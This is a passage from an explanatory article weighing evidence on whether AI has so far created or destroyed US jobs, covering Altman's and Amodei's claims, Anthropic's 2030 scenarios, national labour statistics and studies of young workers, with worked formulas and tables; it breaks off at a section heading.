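Much of any net gain in jobs would therefore have to come from sources the framework doesn't cover. Richmond sorted existing occupations, so the results leave out new kinds of work. The framework also largely omits the effect of customers spending their savings on something else, which could create jobs in occupations that have little to do with AI. These omissions make it a poor basis for confirming or rejecting Altman's claim.

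### New businesses

Altman told Senra that the world was about to see "the greatest boom in people starting smaller businesses", and one official statistic suggests that the boom has already begun. Fore reported that Americans filed 5.7 million applications to start businesses in 2025, the most in the two decades that the Census Bureau has tracked them. By September 2026 they had filed another 4.72 million, about 15 percent more than in the same period of 2025, according to Finder's *New business statistics*.

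Business applications only narrowly set a record in 2025. FRED's *Business Applications*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows 5.41 million applications in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 5.48 million in 2023 and 5.21 million in 2024. The first published total for 2025, 5.62 million, was less than 4 percent above 2021, so AI can't explain most of the 2025 total. The faster growth in 2026 is stronger evidence of an effect from AI.

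But an application is only a request for a tax number. Founder Reports' *How Many Businesses Are Started Each Year?* points out that many applicants have a side project in mind or want a company for tax purposes, and some never open for business. The Census Bureau counts an employer business as formed only when it first owes payroll tax.

Few people who apply to start a business plan to pay wages. The U.S. Census Bureau (2026) counted 497,046 business applications in December 2025, of which 36,806, or about 7 percent, included planned wages. By June 2026, the monthly total had risen 7 percent to 531,423, while the number with planned wages had fallen 3 percent to 35,695 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026*, 2026). Monthly figures are noisy, and two months of data are weak evidence, but this is the pattern one would expect if AI were helping people start businesses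 that employ nobody else.

*AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least four million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to help plan, start, run or grow a business. Most were running ordinary firms such as online shops, restaurants and consulting practices. If AI does the work of a first hire, the owner hires a person later or not at all. AI replaces nobody when the owner could never have afforded an employee, but other owners would once have paid for help. In July OpenAI gave the example of a small-business owner who can now draft advertising copy, review a contract and do basic financial analysis alone. Layoff counts don't include a copywriter who misses out on that work.

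At a conference in March, Altman described the same thing among start-ups, with new companies deliberately keeping their headcount low and spending the money on computing power instead. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he had also seen founders in India attempting "zero person" start-ups, in which AI writes the software, handles the legal work and answers customers.

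Job losses can even increase the number of business applications. A copywriter who loses her job to AI may file one when she sets up as a freelancer. If the business supports her, she has replaced the job she lost, with no net gain in jobs. The payroll survey counts only the loss because it leaves out the self-employed.

### From few losses to a net gain

If Altman is right about everything that has held the losses down, AI has destroyed few jobs, and the gains need not be large to exceed the losses. If AI had removed or prevented only 50,000 American jobs, for example, 60,000 new ones would be enough, but 40,000 would not. Altman's remarks about inboxes, jagged models and inertia don't establish whether AI has created enough jobs to exceed the losses.

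Slow adoption also limits the gains from cheaper production, as do models that can do only small tasks. Levie's mechanism depends on higher productivity, but when Altman posted his claim, The Decoder noted that no study had found a significant effect of AI on overall measured productivity.

Data-centre construction can create jobs before businesses adopt AI. Goldman Sachs credits it with 200,000 US jobs since 2022, though the bank estimates a net loss of jobs from AI. Counting construction jobs is probably the most defensible way to reach Altman's conclusion, but those jobs have little to do with his remark that the heaviest users of AI are hiring most.

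Showing a net gain from the use of AI would require finding occupations where AI lowered prices and employment then rose faster than in similar occupations that AI had not affected. Extra hiring at companies that use AI would have to exceed the jobs lost at their competitors. New kinds of work would also count, as long as the people doing them would not otherwise have had jobs that AI removed or prevented.

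All of that would then have to exceed the losses, including the jobs that employers never advertised, which leave no record.

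## Amodei's case: more output per worker now, possible lasting job loss later

Altman has said little about how using AI would create jobs. Amodei's May 2026 remark about the 10 percent of a job that AI leaves to people suggests one way it could. He did not claim that this had already added jobs, and the same calculation also supports his worry that this may stop working as AI improves.

### Where the factor of ten comes from

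Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours on each contract, nine of them searching and drafting and one advising the client. If AI takes over the searching and drafting, she can spend her whole week on advice and handle ten times as many contracts.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was recalling arguments by the economists Alex Imas of the University of Chicago and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management. Amodei also mentioned two older ideas, Amdahl's law and the Jevons paradox.

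Amdahl's law comes from computer science. It holds that the part of a process that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. If people still do a share h of the work, and AI makes the rest s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

When h is 0.1, automating the other 90 percent of the job can speed it up by a factor of at most 10, a limit it reaches if the AI's part takes no time. If that part becomes only ten times faster, perhaps because somebody has to check the drafts, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3.

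Most work is still far from that point. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's own research institute, estimates that by mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of the economy's tasks. People used it for those tasks about one time in ten, or for about 1.4 percent of all work. The paper assumes, based on field trials and leading firms, that AI raised productivity by 35 to 57 percent where people used it, while Amodei's example implies a gain of 900 percent.

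Programmers may be closer to it than most workers. Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, said in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) that, apart from coding agents, AI companies had not yet built a product that meaningfully raised productivity for most white-collar workers.

### When higher productivity adds jobs

Amdahl's law concerns output per worker, not the number of workers. If clients want no more contracts than before, a firm that needed ten lawyers now needs one. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the think tank Economic Innovation Group (EIG), raises this possibility in reply to Amodei, suggesting that lawyers might end up with less legal work to do.

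The hope that AI won't cause lasting job loss rests on the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that James Watt's more efficient steam engine had led people to burn more coal, because it made steam power cheap enough for many new uses.

Slok applies this to labour instead of coal. Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, reports that Slok calls it the "Jevons employment effect". As AI lowers the cost of legal, consulting and financial services, Slok expects the number of firms and workers there to grow. In April 2026 he wrote that this pattern "is happening" already. But he attributed a recent fall in youth unemployment to graduates starting their own companies, which, as Angelo points out, is not the same as law firms hiring more juniors.

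Imas is more cautious, arguing in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that even if AI fully automates a task, the result can be either more hiring or mass layoffs. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand and on how many different tasks the job contains.

The role of elasticity is easy to calculate. Let the old cost of a contract be 1, all of it wages. AI cuts the labour in each contract to 0.1 of its old level and adds a cost of its own, c. If competition pushes the price down to cost, the new price is 0.1 + c. At an elasticity of e, customers then buy (0.1 + c)^(−e) times as many contracts as before. Multiplying that by the labour in each contract gives employment, with the old level as 1:

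employment = 0.1 × (0.1 + c)^(−e)

| Elasticity (e) | Employment if AI is free (c = 0) | Employment if c = 0.1 | Employment if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 3.16 | 1.12 | 0.40 |
| **Elasticity needed to break even** | **1.00** | **1.43** | **2.51** |

If AI is free, employment falls by two-thirds at an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triples at 1.5. If AI instead costs a tenth of the old price, the price falls by 80 percent rather than 90, and the break-even elasticity rises to about 1.43. Cheaper AI therefore helps employment here, as long as people keep their 10 percent of the work. Nolan reports that the price businesses pay for a million tokens, the small chunks of text by which AI companies measure use, fell 41 percent between March and September 2026.

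The calculation assumes that wages and quality stay the same and that firms keep none of the saving as extra profit. It also treats wages as the entire old cost, which makes breaking even look easier. If wages were only half the cost, the other half stayed the same and AI were free, the price would fall by 45 percent. Breaking even would then require an elasticity of about 3.9.

The most doubtful assumption is that the elasticity stays constant as the price falls so far. Economists usually estimate elasticities from much smaller price changes. For employment to stay the same, customers must buy ten times as much, and for it to triple, as in the table, they must buy 32 times as much. People might well want that much more software, but a household would still file only one tax return a year.

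The formula covers only the occupation that AI has changed. It leaves out any work that customers create by spending their savings elsewhere.

Anthropic's economists don't assume the Jevons paradox will protect that occupation. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is closely related to e, at 0.5. At that value, when AI helps a worker do a task faster, half the gain goes into doing more of that task and the other half reduces the labour it needs. They acknowledge that published estimates range from below one to above one. Some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

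The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Angelo notes that cash machines did not increase the number of bank tellers in the long run. Accounting software destroyed many bookkeeping jobs even as the accounting industry grew, and the growth went to a smaller number of highly qualified accountants. An industry can therefore grow as it becomes more efficient, as the Jevons paradox predicts, while many of its workers lose their jobs.

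### Why the argument fails near 100 percent

The number of tasks in a job matters because workers need other tasks to do when some are automated. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast two cases in a study for the Brookings Institution. Automatic switching took over nearly all of telephone operators' work, and demand for operators fell sharply. A tool that files an academic economist's expense reports takes over one small task and gives her more time for research, so demand for economists may hold steady or even rise.

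Amodei's 90 percent lies between these cases, and the outcome changes quickly beyond it. Keep AI's cost at 0.1 and the elasticity at 1.5, which is favourable to workers, and let the automated share rise:

| Share of the job AI does | Employment (old level = 1) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.22 |
| 90% | 1.12 |
| 95% | 0.86 |
| 99% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0 |

The price cannot fall below the cost of the AI, so purchases level off at about 32 times the old amount, while the human labour in each contract keeps shrinking towards zero. Going from 90 to 99 percent automation removes nine-tenths of the work that people still had.

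In January, Amodei was worried about AI that can also do the last 10 percent of the work. Making workers more productive does not protect their jobs from such an AI.

### Why speed matters

Even a favourable elasticity takes time to have an effect, because clients have to discover that they can now afford a lawyer, firms have to expand, and people have to train. Suppose AI automates 90 percent of legal work at a cost equal to 10 percent of the original price of the whole service, and demand has an elasticity of 0.5 for the first two years and 1.5 after that. Employment drops to 22 percent of its old level, leaving nearly four-fifths of the profession without legal work for two years, and then recovers to 112 percent. If AI automates 99 percent of the work by then, employment recovers to only 27 percent.

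Amodei raised this problem himself in May, saying that "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and warning that straining the economy more than usual could cause a "big disruption". Lichtenberg says the Jevons paradox stops working under this condition, and points out that the decline in bank tellers was spread over two decades.

The effect on jobs, however, depends on how fast companies put AI to use. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, expects the technology to keep improving very fast but to spread through the economy "more slowly" than most people assume, Nolan reports. If he is right, demand will have more time to catch up.

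### Amodei's position in June

In his June essay, Amodei argued that AI could disrupt work more than earlier technologies did because it may replace human thinking more generally and change the economy much faster. Economists usually expect workers to recover through the Jevons paradox or through comparative advantage, the principle that people can still earn a living by specialising in what they are least bad at, even if a machine does everything better. In a footnote, he warns that the pace of AI may overwhelm both mechanisms.

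He still expected AI to bring new opportunities, and said that Anthropic tries to help its customers do more with the staff they have. But he saw a "decent possibility" of lasting job loss despite such efforts, because the cause may lie in the technology itself. On that view, today's gains in output per worker would last only as long as there is part of the job that AI cannot do.

His examples of opportunity are also less reassuring about jobs than about wealth, because the businesses he described employ hardly anyone. He predicted that individuals would build billion-dollar companies on their own, and noted that teams of a few people already run businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

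Amodei wants policies that buy time by slowing job losses and supporting the people affected. He proposes incentives including tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, training grants, and wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job.

Anthropic (2026) arranged more detailed proposals by the unemployment rate:

- **About 5 percent:** The headline figures look normal, but workers' skills are losing value quickly. Anthropic would expand personal investment accounts, which could hold shares in AI companies, and make it easier to enter licensed occupations.
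- **About 10 percent:** Unemployment benefits would last longer automatically, and people who cannot find a first job could also get payments. Anthropic would support rules that slow the pace of displacement, provided they apply to every firm.
- **Above historical peaks:** Besides universal basic income, the options include taxes on the use of AI and more public spending on work such as teaching and care. Anthropic says it is not ready to advocate specific new taxes or redistribution schemes for this case.

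The company pledged $350 million to help work through solutions, according to Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?*

The evidence for these measures is mixed. Anthropic cites American research in which wage insurance got people back to work, and also less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. It warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could be harmful if work became permanently scarce, because they tie people's income more closely to having a job.

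### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 Korinek and colleagues estimated how mild or severe the disruption might be. They divide American workers into the roughly 62 percent with cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work), which AI affects directly, and the rest, whose work, such as construction, it does not directly affect. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, the economy produces more and needs more workers in the second group. But an office worker can't quickly become an electrician, so unemployment rises while people look for jobs and change occupations.

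The paper describes three scenarios and attaches no probabilities to them.

| Situation at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those that AI does without a worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
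| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0% | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Workers' share of national income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario described in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026), nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI, and fewer than half of them find new ones. The average wage still rises, but cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less than they would have without AI, while everyone else earns 33.6 percent more.

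In these calculations, the labour force is the same size with and without AI, so the difference in unemployment is AI's net effect on jobs. By 2030, AI has destroyed more jobs than it has created in all three scenarios, with net losses of about 0.1, 0.8 and 8.1 percent of the labour force.

The result depends heavily on wages. Korinek and colleagues also ran the extreme scenario with cognitive pay free to fall immediately. Overall unemployment was 3.1 percent, lower than without AI, but cognitive workers' pay was 42 percent lower than it would have been. AI can therefore create more jobs than it destroys while badly hurting most office workers.

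Nolan points out that the model leaves out the drop in spending by people who lose their jobs, which would normally lead to further job losses. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could threaten the manual jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to move into. These gaps make the forecasts too optimistic. In the other direction, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* acknowledges that the model excludes the extra demand from building data centres, and so the jobs that are easiest to credit to AI.

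The extreme scenario is also disputed as a growth forecast, and some reviewers thought it was better read as a thought experiment. Imas, whose work Amodei had recalled in May, and the economist Ben Moll dismissed predictions of double-digit growth within the next decade. Nolan reports that Moll argued such growth would require several things to go right, including automation spreading faster than it ever has and people continuing to spend on whatever AI makes cheap.

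Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expected from AI. When Korinek and colleagues ran the answers through the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment at 4.6 percent. This result reflects public opinion and is not evidence that the scenario will happen. Peter McCrory, a co-author, stressed that the scenarios were "not predetermined", according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

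### How Amodei and Altman could both be right

All three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026, and almost all the difference between them appears after 2027. Korinek and colleagues write that the muted effects so far are consistent with both a future in which AI changes little and the very beginning of a much more extreme one. They cannot yet rule out any of the three scenarios.

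Altman's claim about the past is therefore compatible with Amodei's fears about the future. Suppose AI had added 50,000 American jobs on balance by July 2026 and went on to eliminate several million by 2030. Altman's claim would have been true when he posted it, and Amodei's warning would still have been justified. Similarly, in the table of automated shares, employment is above its old level at 80 and 90 percent but far below it at 99 percent.

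Amodei's case is compatible with Altman's claim but does not support it. If AI was involved in only about 1.4 percent of work by mid-2026, the multiplier had little room to add jobs and AI had little room to eliminate them, so the net effect could easily have been positive or negative.

The same distinction between past and future applies to "We must act now", an open letter that Stanford University's digital economy lab released on 13 July 2026, within about two days of Altman's post. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). They wrote that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time, and that it could bring "large-scale job displacement" but also major gains in living standards. They called for incentives,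 guardrails and institutions to steer AI towards complementing people.

The signatories included some people who don't usually sound the alarm about AI, such as Acemoglu, who doubts that AI will raise productivity much, and Krugman, who thinks AI companies used frightening forecasts to impress investors. Some executives at OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. The four-sentence letter concerns what AI may do over the next ten years and how leaders should respond.

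## The view that national figures show no effect in either direction

Economists who look for AI's effect on employment in national data have mostly not found a clear one. Their results are evidence against the idea that AI has already put millions of people out of work, but they don't support Altman's claim either.

### The Yale Budget Lab's index

In October 2025 Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and two colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab published a study of how far the mix of American occupations had shifted since ChatGPT's release. They reasoned that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, people would be leaving the occupations it affects, and the mix would be changing unusually fast. According to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*, they used a dissimilarity index, which compares each occupation's share of all workers at two dates:

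D = ½ Σ |share now − share then|

The formula adds up the changes in all the shares, ignoring minus signs. It then halves the total, because every point that one occupation loses is gained by others and so is counted twice. Suppose office workers fall from 40 to 38 percent of the workforce, while builders and carers each rise from 30 to 31 percent. The changes add up to 4 points, so D is 2. This means that at least 2 percent of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

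The mix is always shifting a little, so the researchers compared the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. They report in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that the mix changed slightly faster this time, but that the faster change began before ChatGPT came out. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly changed.

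The Lab also found that people from highly exposed occupations did not make up a growing share of the unemployed and were not taking longer to find work. Both would be expected if AI were displacing workers.

Its most recent analysis, dated 14 October 2026, again found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The shifts in the mix of occupations also did not clearly track AI's arrival.

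The researchers acknowledged in 2025 that their method could miss small effects, comparing it to a detector that might overlook a "small fire starting on the stove" but would notice if the house were burning down.

A worse problem for assessing Altman's claim is that D doesn't measure the total number of jobs. If every occupation lost a tenth of its workers, all the shares would stay the same and D would be zero. D also doesn't show whether jobs were gained or lost. Suppose 64 million of a country's 160 million workers are in exposed occupations, a share of 40 percent. If AI destroys a million of those jobs and nobody finds other work, the share falls to 39.6 percent. If AI instead adds a million, the share rises to 40.4 percent. D is about 0.4 in both cases.

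The blogger Dave Friedman has a different objection, that official job categories are too crude to show how AI has changed work. A paralegal who used to draft documents and now checks an AI's drafts is still classified as a paralegal. He is right, but this matters less for a count of jobs, where she is one worker either way, than for the claim that AI has changed nothing.

Exposure scores may be a poor guide to where people use AI. The Lab found little correlation between its scores and Anthropic's data on what people do with its AI model, Claude. If researchers put many heavy users of AI in the less exposed group, a real effect will look smaller than it is.

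### McCrory's essay

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached a similar conclusion in an essay on X in July 2026, less than two weeks after Altman's post. He used a measure of exposure that was closer to actual use, comparing workers whose jobs contain a large share of tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers whose jobs contain a small share. Lichtenberg reports that unemployment had not risen faster among the more exposed workers.

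He also thought the wider labour market looked healthy. Job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people, and employment among people of prime working age was close to its highest level in decades. Layoffs were no higher than before the pandemic and workers were not changing occupations any faster, according to notes on the essay in Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026). He estimated that over the same period AI's output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year.

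McCrory thinks this is because AI's abilities "remain stubbornly jagged". He found no occupation for which Claude handles every task listed in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. People generally make the planning decisions and leave the execution to Claude. Those who know more about the subject succeed more often and recover better from Claude's errors. People also succeed more often with practice, even after six months, which he thinks would not happen if the AI were good enough on its own.

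That is good evidence that companies using AI still need people, but it doesn't establish how many. A company can cut staff without automating any job completely. If AI does 40 percent of the work in a department of five, three people can do the rest, unless the department takes on more work.

His productivity figures are ambiguous in the same way. Output per hour worked grew by 2.0 percent a year from early 2022 to early 2026, compared with 1.6 percent before the pandemic, and it grew faster in industries that use more AI. Over four years the difference adds up to about 1.6 percent. Producing the same output as at the old pace would then have taken 1.6 percent fewer hours of work, equivalent to about 2.5 million jobs. But if the productivity gain led output to rise by more than 1.6 percent, the economy would have needed more hours. McCrory doesn't credit AI with the whole improvement, and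 the evidence for a broad acceleration is mixed.

His forecast, quoted by Lichtenberg, was that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year. If unemployment does rise by July 2027, economists will have to agree on the cause before they can judge whether he was right. He allowed for one large exception, in which AI begins to automate innovation itself, but did not expect that soon. He also noted that hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI had weakened, and said it was difficult to separate AI's effect from those of tighter monetary policy, remote work and the slowdown after the pandemic.

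McCrory's employer sells AI, which is a reason to read his essay with caution. But the essay also casts doubt on his own chief executive's warnings, so he was not simply repeating the company's position.

### Disagreement over the unemployed

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, did find a difference between more and less exposed workers. It found that unemployment had risen more in the more exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Unemployed people from those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, though workers in them were not losing their jobs any faster.

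Kaymak's finding contradicts both McCrory's and the Yale Budget Lab's on how long people stay unemployed. This may be partly because Kaymak ranked occupations by what AI can do, while McCrory ranked them by what people use Claude to automate. The starting date may matter too. In OpenAI's figures, which begin in early 2024, unemployment rose most in the *least* exposed jobs. A comparison that begins in late 2022 includes more of the slump that hit technology companies hard after the pandemic hiring boom.

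Even if Kaymak is right, the effect on the national total may be modest. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, studied why unemployed Americans had been slower to find work or give up looking since July 2023. The slowdown was sharpest among people with steady work histories in highly exposed occupations, but they are a small part of the unemployed and accounted for at most about a third of the overall slowdown. Workers in less exposed occupations accounted for roughly half.

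A third is probably too high an estimate of AI's contribution, since it includes whatever slowed job-finding for everybody. The two economists call AI an "important but not dominant factor". They ranked occupations with an exposure score from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so their ranking may not match what today's models can do.

### The Danish study

All of these American studies have to estimate who uses AI from workers' occupations. Denmark has better data, because Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Emilie Vestergaard of the University of Copenhagen asked workers whether they used AI chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it, then linked the answers to official records of each person's pay, hours and occupation.

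In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) study 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, customer support staff and teachers. They invited 115,000 workers to take part in a survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. The employment records run to December 2024.

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so simply comparing the two groups would have been misleading. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, measuring how each group's pay and hours had changed since November 2022 and subtracting the non-users' change from the users' change.

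The estimates centred on zero. The confidence intervals (the range of effects compatible with the data) ruled out average changes in users' pay or hours of more than 2 percent in either direction. The researchers found no effect even among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots also changed by no more than 2 percent compared with other workplaces.

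Early-career employment fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the United States, but firms that had adopted chatbots were not driving the decline. Between October 2022 and December 2024, early-career workers' share of employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of that, less than a quarter.

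AI had nevertheless changed people's work. About 85 percent of users put the time they saved into other tasks, and in workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on new ones. Teachers, for example, now had to detect homework written by AI. This is an example of the new-task effect, but in Denmark the new tasks mostly went to people who already had jobs.

The 2026 paper is a revision that rules out only effects larger than 2 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, had ruled out effects larger than 1 percent. In Denmark, the 11 occupations make up about 20 percent of all hours worked, and about 43 percent of their workers are at workplaces that encourage chatbots. If the same proportions held among America's 160 million payroll jobs, about 14 million jobs would be at such workplaces, and 2 percent of those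 is about 275,000. Goldman estimates that AI eliminates a net 130,000 US jobs a year. A loss of that size, or an equal gain, would fit within the Danish margin of error.

Another weakness of the method, which Humlum and Vestergaard call the "missing intercept", is that it measures only differences between adopters and non-adopters. If employers in both groups stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, employment would fall equally in each and the estimate would be zero.

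They give several reasons to think this hasn't happened on any large scale. The exposed occupations kept a steady share of Denmark's total hours and pay, and 99.5 percent of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. These are fair points, but the survey covered only people employed in the 11 occupations, so it missed anyone who had failed to get such a job.

The study's age is a bigger limitation. Its records end 19 months before Altman's post, and AI that can carry out long tasks on its own has mostly arrived since then.

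### The American figures for November 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. Revisions also took 78,000 jobs off the totals for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet the unemployment rate fell by a tenth of a point, to 4.0 percent.

Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment could fall even as employers cut jobs because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. It had shrunk by a million over the past year.

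Economists disagreed about whether this was good news. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that payrolls can't grow much when nearly everyone who wants a job has one. On his reading, employers are short of workers, and the weak payroll figure isn't evidence that AI is replacing anyone. But hourly wages had risen only 3 percent in a year while prices rose 3.7 percent, which is odd if employers are competing for scarce staff.

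Altman's supporters could cite the low unemployment rate and his critics the payroll figures, but the breakdown by industry doesn't help either side much. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs. The largest loss he lists was 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, where AI is not an obvious cause.

Payrolls had grown by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). If AI was reducing that growth by 11,000 jobs a month, as Goldman estimates, the average without it would have been 78,000. It would have been 56,000 if AI was instead adding 11,000. Either average would be unremarkable, and the payroll figures give no reason to favour one over the other.

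### What the national figures cannot detect

About 6.9 million Americans were unemployed in November, a rate of 4.0 percent. That implies a labour force of about 172 million, so a tenth of a percentage point is about 170,000 people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the rate from a sample of households and puts the margin of error for a one-month change at about 0.2 points either way, or about 340,000 people. November's fall was well within that margin. Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) reports that the Bureau said the rate had "changed little".

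Averaging over many months reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help with the harder problem of knowing what unemployment would have been without AI.

Some losses don't appear in the unemployment rate. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that AI had only a slight effect on total unemployment, and that employment of young people in exposed occupations was lower mainly because fewer of them moved straight into work from outside the labour force. The labour force shrank by a million people over the past year. If all of them were counted as unemployed, the unemployment rate would be about 4.6 percent. That is an upper limit, because many of them will have retired or left the country.

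Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tried to allow for this by also counting as unemployed those graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This added nearly two percentage points to recent graduates' unemployment rate, but they still found no statistically significant rise in the rate in summer 2026.

Unemployment can also be low while one part of the economy has a large shortfall of jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

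The report's researchers think AI may have caused part of the shortfall, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The estimate also depends on the trend they chose. The whole shortfall disappears if white-collar employment would have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI. If some of the missing office workers found jobs elsewhere, the national loss is smaller than 1.5 million.

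More time may not settle the matter. Anthropic pointed out in an earlier labour-market study that economists still disagree about whether industrial robots reduced employment and how many American jobs were lost to trade with China.

However, the national figures put rough limits on the answer. The table shows what the unemployment rate would have been without AI, starting from November's 6.9 million unemployed and assuming the labour force would have been the same size.

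| AI's net effect on US jobs so far | Unemployment rate without AI |
|---|---|
| Loss of 5 million | 1.1% |
| Loss of 1 million | 3.4% |
| None | 4.0% |
| Gain of 1 million | 4.6% |
| Gain of 5 million | 6.9% |

A net loss of 5 million jobs is very hard to believe, because it would mean that unemployment without AI would have been about as low as at the height of the Second World War. People leaving the labour force could hide part of such a loss, but hardly all of it. A loss of 1 million is much easier to believe, since unemployment was as low as about 3.4 percent in early 2023.

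A gain of 1 million is just as plausible, because an unemployment rate of 4.6 percent would be ordinary. The absence of a visible effect is therefore strong evidence against the largest feared losses, but not evidence that AI has added jobs.

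## The view that AI is already reducing the hiring of young workers

Hiring of people in their early twenties could fall steeply while the national figures still looked normal. The best-known evidence of such a fall comes from ADP, an American payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford first analysed its records in August 2025. A year later, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the analysis to June 2026 in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* and found that the gap had widened.

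### The Stanford payroll study

The new version follows the same firms every month from January 2021 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. That is enough people to track small groups, such as 22- to 25-year-olds in customer service. National household surveys include too few people in these groups to do so.

The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. On their main scale, a task counts fully if GPT-4 alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if GPT-4 would need extra software to do so.

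Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

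Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent, and total employment in the sample rose by 6 percent. The paper's first finding is that there is no sign of widespread job displacement.

The gap came from hiring, not from firms dismissing young people faster. Departures fell after 2022, and they fell at least as much for young people in the most exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed.

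Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to compare occupations where people mostly hand tasks to AI with those where they mostly work alongside it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where automation was common, and this link was steadily weaker for older workers. Where people worked alongside AI, employment held steady or rose, especially for experienced workers. The researchers think AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge people pick up on the job. That would explain why graduates are affected first, but the link between textbook knowledge and young workers' employment is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for education.

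### What changed from the 2025 version

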